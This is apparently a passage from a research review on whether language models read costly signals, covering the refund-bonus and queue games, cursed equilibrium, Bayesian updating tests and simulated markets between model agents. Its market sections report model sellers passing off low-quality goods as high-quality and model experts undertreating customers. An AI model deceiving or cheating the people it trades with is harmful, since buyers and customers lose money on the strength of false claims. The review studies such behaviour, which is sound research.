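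The runs also included no question about how likely investors thought the invention was to be good. An investor who backs a bonus offer and puts that chance at 67% has read the signal, while one who puts it at 50% has probably been tempted by the money, but both make the same choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured beliefs of this kind in other games, including a version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, in which the models had to work out an opponent's secret card from the actions so far. The researchers asked the models what they believed, used probes to try to read beliefs from the models' internal activity, and scored both against the truth. A question about beliefs would be easy to add to the refund-bonus game, but it might prompt an investor to think about quality for the first time, so some groups should play without it.

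### Results from other models

Kong and colleagues repeated the strategic games with three models from 2025 that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the least guidance each model needed to reproduce the human findings. Each model also reproduced them with every prompt that gave more guidance.

| Model | Queue game | Refund-bonus game |
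|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Context formation and navigation | Context formation and navigation |
| GPT-5 | Context formation | Context formation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Context formation | Context formation |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Context formation and navigation | Baseline |

The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence of inference than GPT-4o's success, because nobody told those two models to update their beliefs. Kong and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning models can often find the right reasoning themselves once they understand the set-up.

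But the description of the set-up is also a hint. It contrasts a bonus that inventors choose after learning the invention's quality with one assigned at random "regardless of invention quality". A reader could easily guess from this contrast that the experiment is about what a chosen bonus reveals. Students in the endogenous condition did not get this hint, because their instructions did not mention random bonuses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed both games when given only the students' instructions.

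The newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the original study. A version of Cason and colleagues' paper dates from May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, and *Management Science* published it in 2025. The context formation prompt uses the paper's own names for the two conditions, which might help a model recall the finding. GPT-5 fails at baseline, so it probably doesn't just repeat the published result whenever it is given the game, but the names could still prompt it to do so. As with the queue, researchers could distinguish recall from reasoning by using a version of the game in which the published result would be wrong.

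Claude Sonnet 4 passed the refund-bonus game at baseline, yet it needed the most guidance in the queue game, where the reasoning is simpler. If it had a general ability to infer quality from other people's choices, we would expect the opposite. Kong and colleagues read its traces, judged that its reasoning in the refund-bonus game still differed from people's, and concluded that even a strong model needs the set-up described. They don't explain how it passed. The model may have offered the bonus for most good inventions when playing an inventor, and seen the bonus only as extra money when playing an investor. That would be enough to produce the human pattern.

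Kong and colleagues were probably right to discount that pass, but doing so shows that even they did not treat passing the statistical test as sufficient. In the end they relied on their reading of the traces, and they describe general patterns without reporting how many traces contained a given step. The traces also can't be compared with the students' reasoning, because the student experiment recorded only choices. "Unlike people's" here therefore means unlike the reasoning that the theory attributes to people.

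A third experiment in the same paper gives some support to the idea that interpreting other players is the hard part. GPT-4o had to decide whether to buy ordinary packaged goods at various prices, a task in which nobody else's choices mattered. At baseline it often turned down free products because it took a price of zero for a mistake. Explaining in the prompt that the researchers were varying the price on purpose was enough to make its purchases fall steadily as the price rose, as people's do. The navigation prompt brought no clear improvement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways, such as length and the number of rules.

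### How far the results apply to current models

Besides the risk of memorization, Kong and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their three experiments may not represent longer or more complicated settings, such as organizations. They changed only the prompts and did not try to improve the models by further training. Their evaluation also cannot keep up with new model releases.

GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence about what a model of late 2026 would do with the same instructions, because newer models are more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, using an arbitrary scale that sets GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. A slightly later version of GPT-4o than the one in these runs scores 129, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 161. GPT-4o is therefore further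 behind GPT-5 than GPT-5 is behind Claude Fable 5, and companies have released stronger models since June.

Current models can do the calculation that the navigation prompt calls for. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested belief updating partly in invented worlds, where a model had to identify a fictional type of protein from the results of fictional experiments. They generated each world from scratch, so no model could have memorized the answers, and they could compare each model's posterior with the correct one. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence.

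The refund-bonus game needs only one update between two possibilities, which is far easier. But an investor has to work out how likely each type of inventor is to offer the bonus by thinking about what the inventor stands to gain, whereas a protein in these worlds doesn't choose its results, which follow probabilities fixed by its type. A model that updates perfectly on probabilities it has been given could still treat the bonus as just extra money.

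As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the refund-bonus game on newer models. The most similar later experiment is a crowdfunding game in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026). In its basic version, 15 simulated backers each have one unit of money, and the founder needs 14 units to launch. If the campaign launches, each backer receives 1.15 units, while money left in the bank earns 3% per round. If it never launches, backers get their pledges back but lose the interest.

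Each backer states the probability that they will pledge, from 0 to 100, and gives a reason of at most 40 words. This is a finer measure than a yes or no, but it measures the backer's intention rather than their belief about the project. The prompt also states the reward in advance and the founder promises no bonus, so backers get no signal of quality. They only have to guess whether enough others will pledge in time, which is the coordination problem that Tabarrok's contract was originally meant to solve.

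## Whether the failure lies in the arithmetic or in seeing that a choice is informative

GPT-4o's investors treated a chosen bonus only as extra money. They may not have seen that the bonus should change their beliefs, or they may have seen this but been unable to calculate by how much. Better arithmetic would help only in the second case.

### Calculation when the likelihoods are known

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) tested the calculation without a sender. It took experiments that economists had run on people and repeated them with three generations of ChatGPT. The experimenter has two bingo cages, A and B, each with a known mix of two kinds of ball, and picks a cage by a random method with known odds, such as rolling a die. The subject sees a few balls drawn from that cage and says which cage they probably came from.

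Suppose two-thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are red, and the die picks A one time in three. Three of the four balls the subject sees are red. That result is about 1.6 times as likely from A as from B, but B was twice as likely to begin with, so the chance of A is 44% and the subject should answer B. A subject who ignores the prior will answer A.

Mu and colleagues scored each subject by efficiency, meaning expected winnings as a share of the best possible. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored 75%, GPT-4 scored 93% and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 99%. People scored 96%. Even guessing gets a high score on this scale. If the best rule picks the right cage 70% of the time, tossing a coin is 71% efficient, so GPT-3.5 may have done little better than guess.

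In their written answers, GPT-3.5 ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally recognized that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra errors. GPT-4o made them much less often. People reached 96% even though only about half of them could be described as Bayesians who make random errors. Many mistakes don't change which of the two cages a subject chooses. For example, a subject who puts the chance of A at 20% gives the same answer as one who correctly puts it at 44%.

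These results are now out of date. In a limited test, Mu and colleagues found that o1, an early reasoning model, was close to 100% efficient, and the newer reasoning models in Filbry and colleagues' tests computed posteriors exactly. But the old results are still useful because they show that GPT-4o, which failed the queue and refund-bonus games without extra guidance, could do harder arithmetic than either game required.

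### Calculation when nobody states the likelihoods

In the cage experiments, the instructions contain the likelihoods. If two-thirds of the balls in cage A are red, a ball drawn from it will be red two-thirds of the time. An investor in the refund-bonus game has to derive the likelihoods from the inventors' incentives.

An experiment in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* comes close to isolating this step. A model sees an opponent's past moves in a repeated game and has to identify which of two types the opponent is. In the easiest version, the prompt states how often each type makes each move. In an intermediate version, the prompt still states these frequencies, but they change with the color of the round. In the hardest, the prompt gives only the types' payoffs, so the model must first work out how each type would play.

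The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, both by asking the models and by reading beliefs from their internal activity. In the easiest version, readings from the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when the strategies depended on the color, and was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing when the models were given only the payoffs.

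So models that can match behavior to a stated strategy may fail when they have to derive the strategy from incentives. But the experiment probably overstates how hard a signalling game would be. Its hardest version requires solving two payoff tables for an equilibrium in which both players randomize, which is much harder than seeing that a bad project is more likely to miss its target. The colored rounds also lowered accuracy without involving incentives, so some of the drop must come from having more steps to combine.

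The larger models chose the best response to the opponent most often in the hardest version, where they were worst at identifying the opponent's type. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. A researcher who looked only at the models' choices would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what they had inferred.

Models can learn the missing step from examples. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) wrote demonstrations that calculate what the opponent's action would earn in each possible hidden state, then compare the results to form a belief. In the refund-bonus game, such a demonstration would calculate what the bonus earns an inventor whose invention is good and what it earns one whose invention is bad. Kong and colleagues' navigation prompt told GPT-4o to state the likelihoods but didn't explain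 how to find them. Gandhi and colleagues report that models older than GPT-4o generalized almost perfectly from their demonstrations to new small games, including ones with hidden information.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned cursedness into a formal model. Their cursed player correctly predicts how often other players take each action, and goes wrong only in linking the actions to types. The Greek letter χ (chi) measures the mistake on a scale from 0 to 1. The player acts as if, with probability χ, the others would behave the same way whatever their type. After seeing an action, such a player believes:

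cursed posterior = (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior + χ × prior

At χ = 0 this is Bayes' rule, and at χ = 1 the player learns nothing from what others do.

The investor in the earlier example has received no negative report and knows that a bonus is twice as common for good inventions as for bad ones. The prior is 1/2 and the Bayesian posterior is 2/3. The last column gives the value of investing a dollar in an invention that is sure to go ahead.

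| χ | Chance of a good invention after a bonus | Value of investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | $2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | $2.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $2.00 |

The safe option pays $2.50, so the investor should stop investing once χ passes 0.25. An investor with a χ of 0.3 has understood most of what the bonus reveals but makes the same choice as one who has understood nothing.

Cursedness can also make people too willing to trade. In Eyster and Rabin's example, the price of a used car is fixed at $1,000, and the car is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad car is worth nothing to anyone, while a good one is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to the buyer. No owner of a good car would accept $1,000, so an owner's willingness to sell proves that the car is bad. A fully cursed buyer overlooks this and values the car at $1,500. A buyer with cursedness χ values it at $1,500 × χ, so anyone with a χ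 above two-thirds buys a worthless car.

Full cursedness also removes the sender's reason to signal, because receivers ignore the signal. Eyster and Rabin show that costly signalling cannot occur in a fully cursed equilibrium, though milder cursedness can create or eliminate it. The mistake GPT-4o's inventors made concerned what investors already knew, rather than what anyone can learn from someone else's action, so it was not cursedness.

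Cursedness would explain why GPT-4o's investors treated chosen and random bonuses alike. It would not explain why they invested, because a fully cursed investor puts the chance of a good invention at 50% and should always take the safe option. It also does not explain why the students backed so many random bonuses, since those contained no information to neglect.

### How cursed people are

Eyster and Rabin compared their model with data from experiments on auctions, trade and voting. Except in one condition of one experiment, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted people's behavior better than full rationality did.

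The best-known symptom is the winner's curse. When several people bid for something that is worth the same unknown amount to all of them, the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. A bidder who doesn't allow for this will often pay more than the prize is worth. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), the winner's curse persists in the laboratory despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students.

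People sometimes do worse than even full cursedness predicts. In one game that Eyster and Rabin discuss, a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to its owner, and it is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer who doesn't know the value. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts only if the company is worth less than the offer to them. When the owner accepts an offer of 60, the company is therefore worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the buyer should offer zero.

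A fully cursed buyer would offer 37.5. In the original experiment, most people offered between 50 and 75. In a later one, 20 rounds with feedback lowered the average offer only from 57 to 55. Cursedness predicts the direction of this error but not its full size, so a researcher who finds a large mistake shouldn't assume that cursedness explains all of it.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of χ for a language model. An experimenter could easily get a rough one by asking the model for its beliefs. If the prior is 50% and the correct posterior is 67%, an answer of 60% implies a χ of about 0.4. But a model that updates too little on every kind of evidence would give the same answer, so the experimenter couldn't conclude from this estimate alone that the model has trouble learning from other people's choices in particular.

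The closest existing test is in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), where GPT-4o bid in auctions modeled on a classic winner's-curse experiment. When the highest bidder paid their own bid, winners lost money on average in every version. The curse was much weaker when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Both results are consistent with cursedness, but they would also be expected if the model bid too high for any other reason, since paying the second-highest bid reduces the cost of overbidding.

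### Updates that ignore the strength of the evidence

A cursed player's belief always moves in the right direction, and it moves further when the evidence is stronger, but it moves too little. Researchers can therefore tell cursedness from a more basic problem, in which the size of an update has little to do with the evidence.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama-3.1-70B had the more basic problem of not seeing that a choice is informative. They compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs about an opponent's hidden cards in two-player poker with two correct answers, one based only on the cards the model could see and the other also on how the opponent had bet. The model's beliefs were closer to the answer that ignored the betting, as cursedness would predict, but only by 0.014 on a scale from zero to about one.

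The updates don't fit cursedness. Their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. The model also gave the weakest hands a 17% probability when the correct figure was 66%. Most poker hands are poor, so this error may have little to do with reading the opponent. Telling such a model that a bet is informative would not be enough, because it already changes its beliefs after a bet, but by amounts almost unrelated to the information in the bet.

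In a second example, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Other hints attributed the opinion to the user's friend or dog. The researchers sampled hundreds of answers per question to measure how far each hint shifted the odds of the suggested answer.

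The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion shifted the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. A shift of 2 raises the probability of an answer from 25% to about 71%. When a friend could easily sway a model on a question, a dog usually could too.

Guo and colleagues then stated how reliable the source was. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its opinion should shift the log-odds by:

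log(3r / (1 − r))

A suggestion should leave the log-odds of the suggested answer unchanged when the source's accuracy, r, is 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and should lower them when r is below that. A source that is right only 5% of the time is good evidence *against* the answer it suggests. Raising r from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds, making the odds about 360 times higher. It added 1.46 in Qwen, a factor of about 4, and 0.40 in Gemma, a factor of 1.5. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when told that the source was *never* right.

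The models could move away from an answer. When a professor thought that the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models didn't work out for themselves that they should choose a different answer from a source that is nearly always wrong. Even a source described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of its answer by about 0.44, although knowing its motive should have made the models more suspicious.

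Unlike in the refund-bonus game, the prompt here gave the likelihoods, and the models had no incentives to analyze except the malicious actor's. So the failure is neither cursedness nor an inability to predict what a sender would do. A model with this weakness might treat any bonus as good news. In the refund-bonus game, it would then invest more after both chosen and random bonuses, and its choices would look the same as those of an investor attracted by the extra money.

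Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model to expect one informative source and one uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. The model then followed the uninformative source as well. They could not check whether Qwen and Gemma had learned the habit this way. The models in the main study also had only two to four billion parameters, because measuring the shifts took so many samples. Larger models may weigh sources better.

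### Beliefs that don't reach the choice

A receiver can also read a signal correctly and then fail to act on it. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked for this in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters as each played five games with hidden information. At every decision, the researchers recorded the model's action and, in a separate request, asked what it believed the opponent was hiding.

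The models' stated beliefs moved only 16% to 29% of the way from a uniform guess to the correct posterior, which Kingston and colleagues calculated by assuming that the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. The models' actions also had little to do with these beliefs. Where a model's play varied with its situation, its actions suited its stated belief more often than chance by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but less often than chance by 4 points for OLMo.

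Kingston and colleagues examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a good player would vary its action. In 10 of them, the model always took the same action. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer every time. When they allowed a little randomness, constant play became much rarer, but the models' beliefs were no better.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* also found a gap between models' beliefs and their actions. In its two-action games, about 95% of the time, the three open models would have earned more by choosing the best response to the beliefs researchers read from their internal activity. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, judged by its stated beliefs, the gap was much smaller in games with two actions but returned in games with three. Investors in the refund-bonus game have only two options, so this is probably a smaller obstacle for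 current models than the earlier steps.

### Learning how an opponent thinks

Other experiments suggest that stronger models can infer something about a mind from its actions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games repeatedly against a computer program. Mentalization is the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and to use those inferences in one's own choices.

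In each round of the inspection game, the player, as an employee, decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The program playing the employer tracked the player's choices and accounted for the player's reactions to its own choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged a payoff of 0.53 and people averaged 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37, but it averaged 0.56 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's move before choosing.

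The improvement from this prompt is weaker evidence of mentalization than it seems. DeepSeek's earnings also rose, from 0.36 to 0.50, although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more with predictions that were worse than chance. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, which an employer can easily exploit, so simply varying its choices would have raised its earnings.

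The second game, rock-paper-scissors, gives better evidence. Sohail and colleagues used three programs of increasing sophistication as opponents and disguised the moves as letters, because models have habits tied to the usual names. People did slightly worse as the opponent became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. The researchers estimated from the choices that GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one step further than each of the three opponents. People clearly did this only against the simplest program.

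GPT-5 can therefore work out how an opponent chooses its moves when it has dozens of rounds to do so. In a signalling game, the receiver may see only one action and has to infer from it a fact that determines what their own choice is worth. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner depends only on the two moves, and the program has no private knowledge that could change the payoffs. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed and fully rational players behave identically when nobody's payoff depends on what the others privately know, so a fully cursed player could in principle have matched GPT-5's results.

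### Learning preferences from choices

The task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) is more like reading a signal, though the sender isn't trying to influence anyone. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveler with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the traveler wanted. Someone who picks a ten-hour flight for $150 over a five-hour flight for $370 reveals something about how they value time and money. To learn from this, the assistant must work out which kinds of traveler would have made that choice, just as an investor must work out which kinds of inventor would have offered the bonus.

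Qiu and colleagues built a Bayesian program that does this perfectly and compared it with models and people on new sets of flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

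Most models learned almost nothing after the first choice. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that untrained models fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. An assistant that follows this rule assumes the traveler's preferences from the start, so it doesn't use the traveler's choices to infer them.

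Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on transcripts of the Bayesian program, a method they call Bayesian teaching. Gemma 2 9B's final score rose from 37% to 76%. Training on transcripts of an assistant that always recommended the right flight raised it only to 61%. The Bayesian program's early mistakes were apparently useful, perhaps because they showed what a sensible guess looks like when there is still little evidence.

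The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, so they had learned more than facts about flights. This suggests that even a small model can learn to treat choices as evidence, and that the original failure did not come from a fixed limit on its capacity. But the travelers had no reason to mislead the assistant, and nobody has reported whether such training helps with a sender who wants the receiver to draw a particular conclusion.

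### Which explanation fits which model

Miscalculation is a good explanation for GPT-3.5's failure, since the model left out the prior even when the instructions stated it. The smallest models in the later studies, and Llama-3.1-70B at poker, update by nearly the same amount whatever the evidence. A prompt explaining what a bonus means might make these models respond more strongly to bonuses without making them any better at judging a particular one.

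GPT-4o used Bayes' rule almost perfectly when the question called for it. But in the queue and refund-bonus games, it did not treat other players' choices as evidence until a prompt told it to update its beliefs. The best explanation is that it neglected the link between a player's action and type, and also made separate mistakes about the payoffs.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only a description of the experimental conditions to pass both games. If they inferred quality from the bonus after reading that description, they could already do every step and had lacked only a reason to look for information in the sender's choice, which would be a milder failing than GPT-4o's.

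Poker offers some evidence that the neglect persisted in later models. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models play better than their predecessors but don't seem to consider the range of hands an opponent could hold. The strongest of them, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, also misread about 2% of its own hands, so not every bad decision came from failing to read the opponent. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) attributes the models' poor play to several causes, including relying on rules of thumb, misunderstanding facts and failing to carry out their own plans.

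Eyster and Rabin hoped that a single value of χ might describe a person's behavior across many games. That seems unlikely to work for a language model. GPT-5's χ would have to fall sharply when the prompt included a few sentences about the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the refund-bonus game unaided but needed the most help in the simpler queue game, so its χ would have to be lower in the refund-bonus game.

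## Costly signals between language models in simulated markets and bargaining

When language models trade with each other, a costly signal can fail because the sender doesn't send it or because the receiver doesn't read it. Kong and colleagues' refund-bonus test couldn't distinguish these failures because it recorded only which inventions got funding. Three studies from 2026 put models on both sides of a trade and recorded more of what each side did.

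*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop where sellers can back a claim about quality with a bond. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for expert services such as medical treatment or car repair, where an expert's prices show whether they would profit from cheating. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models bargain over a supply contract when only the buyer knows how well the product will sell.

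| | Online shop | Expert services | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Quality of the product | Which treatment the customer needs, and whether the expert will provide it | Whether the buyer's demand is high or low |
| Signal | A bond the seller forfeits for a false claim | Equal profit on both treatments | Size of the buyer's first order |
| Prediction | Honest sellers post the bond, and buyers refuse high-quality claims without it | Experts price this way and treat honestly | The two types order different amounts and agree at once |
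| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Nine, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba |
| Main sample | 10 markets of 10 rounds | 600 one-round markets | 2,160 negotiations |
| Measures | Sending, in part | Sending and reading | Sending, and reading only indirectly |

### A bond that dishonest sellers should lose

In the online shop, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. For each unit, the seller chooses whether to make it high or low quality and which quality to claim. A high-quality unit costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to the buyer, while a low-quality unit costs $2 and is worth $4. The price depends only on the claim, at $8 for high quality and $3 for low. A seller who passes off a low-quality unit as high-quality therefore earns $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses $4.

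Buyers can rate sellers in every market. In half of the markets, sellers can also attach a warrant to a listing. For a high-quality claim, this means putting up $8, which the buyer can win by paying $1 to challenge a false claim. An honest seller always gets the bond back, so the warrant costs that seller nothing. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a dishonest seller who offers the warrant earns on average:

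$6 − $8 × p

This is less than the $4 from selling honestly once p is above 25%. Buyers see the true quality after they buy, so a cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging and should always challenge. The dishonest seller then loses $2 on the sale. In the separating equilibrium, sellers therefore offer warrants on honest high-quality listings, and buyers refuse any high-quality claim that lacks one.

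| Sales per market | Without warrants | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low quality, honestly described | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |

Deceptive sales fell by about 70%, and both sides earned more. But this shows only that sellers became more honest when warrants were available. Lei and colleagues don't report how often sellers offered a warrant, or whether buyers preferred warranted listings to free claims. In both versions, buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale and did, so total sales depended only on how much sellers listed. The rise from 357 to about 462 sales per market therefore doesn't show, as the paper suggests, that buyers treated warrants as a sign of credibility.

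The reported profits suggest that no buyer won a challenge. With warrants, 364.6 sales at a profit of $4, 83.0 at $1 and 14.0 at $6 add up to $1,625.40, exactly the sellers' reported total. Each forfeited bond would have reduced that total by $8. The buyers' reported gains also match a market with no successful challenges. Unless both totals leave out the penalties, no seller lost a bond, so each of the 14 deceptive sales either had no warrant or went unchallenged. In the separating equilibrium, buyers would have refused the sales without a warrant and challenged the deceptive ones with a warrant.

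Even a clear preference for warranted listings would have been weak evidence of inference. A buyer who pays for high quality, gets low quality and wins the challenge still ends up $3 ahead, so the warrant is valuable as insurance even to a buyer who infers nothing from it. The instructions also supplied much of the inference. Buyers read that they should consider whether a listing had a warranty ("seller has something at risk"), and sellers read that a warrant signals confidence.

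Incentives don't easily explain the sellers' honesty. Since everything sold, a seller who cared only about profit would have made nine low-quality units per round, claimed they were high quality without offering a warrant, and earned $54. The average seller made about $12 per round without warrants and $16 with them. The sellers may not have realized that everything would sell, because their instructions said that buyers had limited budgets and that good ratings might attract more buyers.

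Deception also varied for reasons unrelated to warrants. In another set of runs, sellers could message each other, and each market opened with a notice about rising fees, a price war or an unpaid loan. Lei and colleagues expected this pressure to encourage cheating, but deceptive sales in the markets without warrants averaged 7 to 10, fewer than the 14 in the original markets with warrants. Adding warrants reduced them to one or none under two of the notices and hardly changed them under the price war. The size of the warrants' effect is uncertain, because each condition had only five markets and changing the text changed the results so much.

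### Prices that remove the temptation to cheat

The expert-service markets offer a better test of reading signals, because customers can stay away. Four experts compete for four customers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Only the expert can tell which. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a minor one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away keeps 1.6.

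In the relevant version, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert can't charge for a major treatment and give a minor one. But the expert can still give the wrong treatment, and a selfish expert will give whichever has the higher mark-up (price minus cost). If the mark-ups are equal, the expert has no financial reason to give the wrong one. Competition should then push prices down to 3 and 7, leaving the expert a profit of 1 on either treatment and the customer an average gain of 5.

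This differs a little from Spence's model. Equal mark-ups show that an expert has nothing to gain from cheating, not that the expert is an honest type. The customer still has to predict what the expert will do from the expert's payoffs.

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 for every expert and customer, and gave the experts one of four instructions about what to care about. The 600 markets covered three sets of rules, so each instruction had 50 markets under this set. The table shows the average prices and what a customer should expect from an expert who follows the mark-ups.

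| Experts told to care about | Prices (minor, major) | Mark-ups | Customer's expected gain | Customers who came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 5, 9 | 3, 3 | 3 | None |
| Nothing specified | 4, 7 | 2, 1 | 1 | All |
| Fairness | 6, 8 | 4, 2 | −1 | None |
| The total payoff | 2, 3 | 0, −3 | 3 | All |

Only the experts told to maximize their own payoff set equal mark-ups, and no customer went to them. Every customer went to the experts with no stated goal, whose prices made it more profitable to give everyone the minor treatment. Giving everyone that treatment would leave a customer with an average payoff of 1, less than the 1.6 for staying away.

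The rule "go if the prices are low" explains customers' choices in all four rows. Each treatment is cheaper in both accepted pairs than in either refused pair. Erlei and Meub also suggest that customers doubted the honesty of experts who had nothing to gain from cheating. That distrust would have been justified, because the experts with equal mark-ups mostly intended to cheat. At those prices, customers gain nothing on average if experts give everyone the minor treatment. But distrust doesn't explain why customers went to experts who stood to gain by cheating them.

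The equal mark-ups may not have been a signal either. An expert who adds 3 to each cost will set prices of 5 and 9 without considering what customers might conclude. An expert who understood the incentive would also have seen that cheating at those prices earned nothing extra.

Customers who visited the experts told to maximize the total payoff did very well, gaining about 7.5 on average, because these experts treated honestly and charged less for the major treatment than it cost them. The customers could not see the instruction, and the prices gave them no reason to expect honest treatment. They chose these experts for their low prices.

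Customers didn't learn from experience to read the mark-ups. Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets in which customers saw their own results after each round. When experts had no stated goal and customers couldn't identify them from one round to the next, customers entered the market 98.5% of the time. The experts intended to give the minor treatment for every big problem, and customers earned an average of 1.3 per round, again less than if they had stayed out. In the human experiment these markets were based on, customers earned 2.2, and experts undertreated 53% of big problems.

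Making the treatment visible also raised the market's efficiency (the share of the possible gains from trade that the players realized) from 13% to 34% among people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% among models with no stated goal. GPT-5.1 had answered all the comprehension questions correctly, so it probably knew the rules but failed to work out what they implied about the experts.

### An order that reveals the buyer's demand

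In the supply-contract game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. A high-demand buyer can expect to sell about 80 units and a low-demand buyer about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal at a stated discount rate, which may differ between the two sides.

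The best order is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one, which creates a joint profit of about $2,161 or $961. A high-demand buyer might order 40 to look like a low-demand one and pay less, but this means giving up half the sales. Suppose the buyer keeps a share s of whatever joint profit the seller believes there is. The high-demand buyer then earns:

ordering 80: $2,161 × s

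ordering 40: $239 + $961 × s

The $239 is a bonus a high-demand buyer gets from pretending to have low demand, because it is almost certain to sell all 40 units, while a real low-demand buyer would sometimes have unsold stock. Ignoring delay, pretending is profitable only if s is below about 20%. A small order is therefore much more expensive for the high-demand type unless the seller takes nearly everything.

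In Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium, a buyer who moves first reveals their type through what they order, and the two sides agree in the first round. A seller who moves first offers a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse. A refusal reveals that the buyer has low demand, and the two sides then agree on the buyer's counteroffer in the second round.

In the main sample, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

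| | Buyer moves first | Seller moves first |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity proposed | 77.8 (high demand), 41.6 (low) | 60.5 on average |
| Final quantity, high demand | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Final quantity, low demand | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| Final price per unit, high demand | $42.89 | $41.80 |
| Final price per unit, low demand | $40.32 | $42.27 |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Rounds in the benchmark | 1.00 | 1.50 |

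When buyers moved first, their orders clearly revealed their type. But a buyer who never thought about the seller would have made nearly the same orders, since 80 and 40 are the most profitable quantities. In the benchmark, low-demand buyers sometimes signal deliberately by ordering a little less than 40, which makes imitation less attractive. The models' low-demand buyers instead opened a little above 40.

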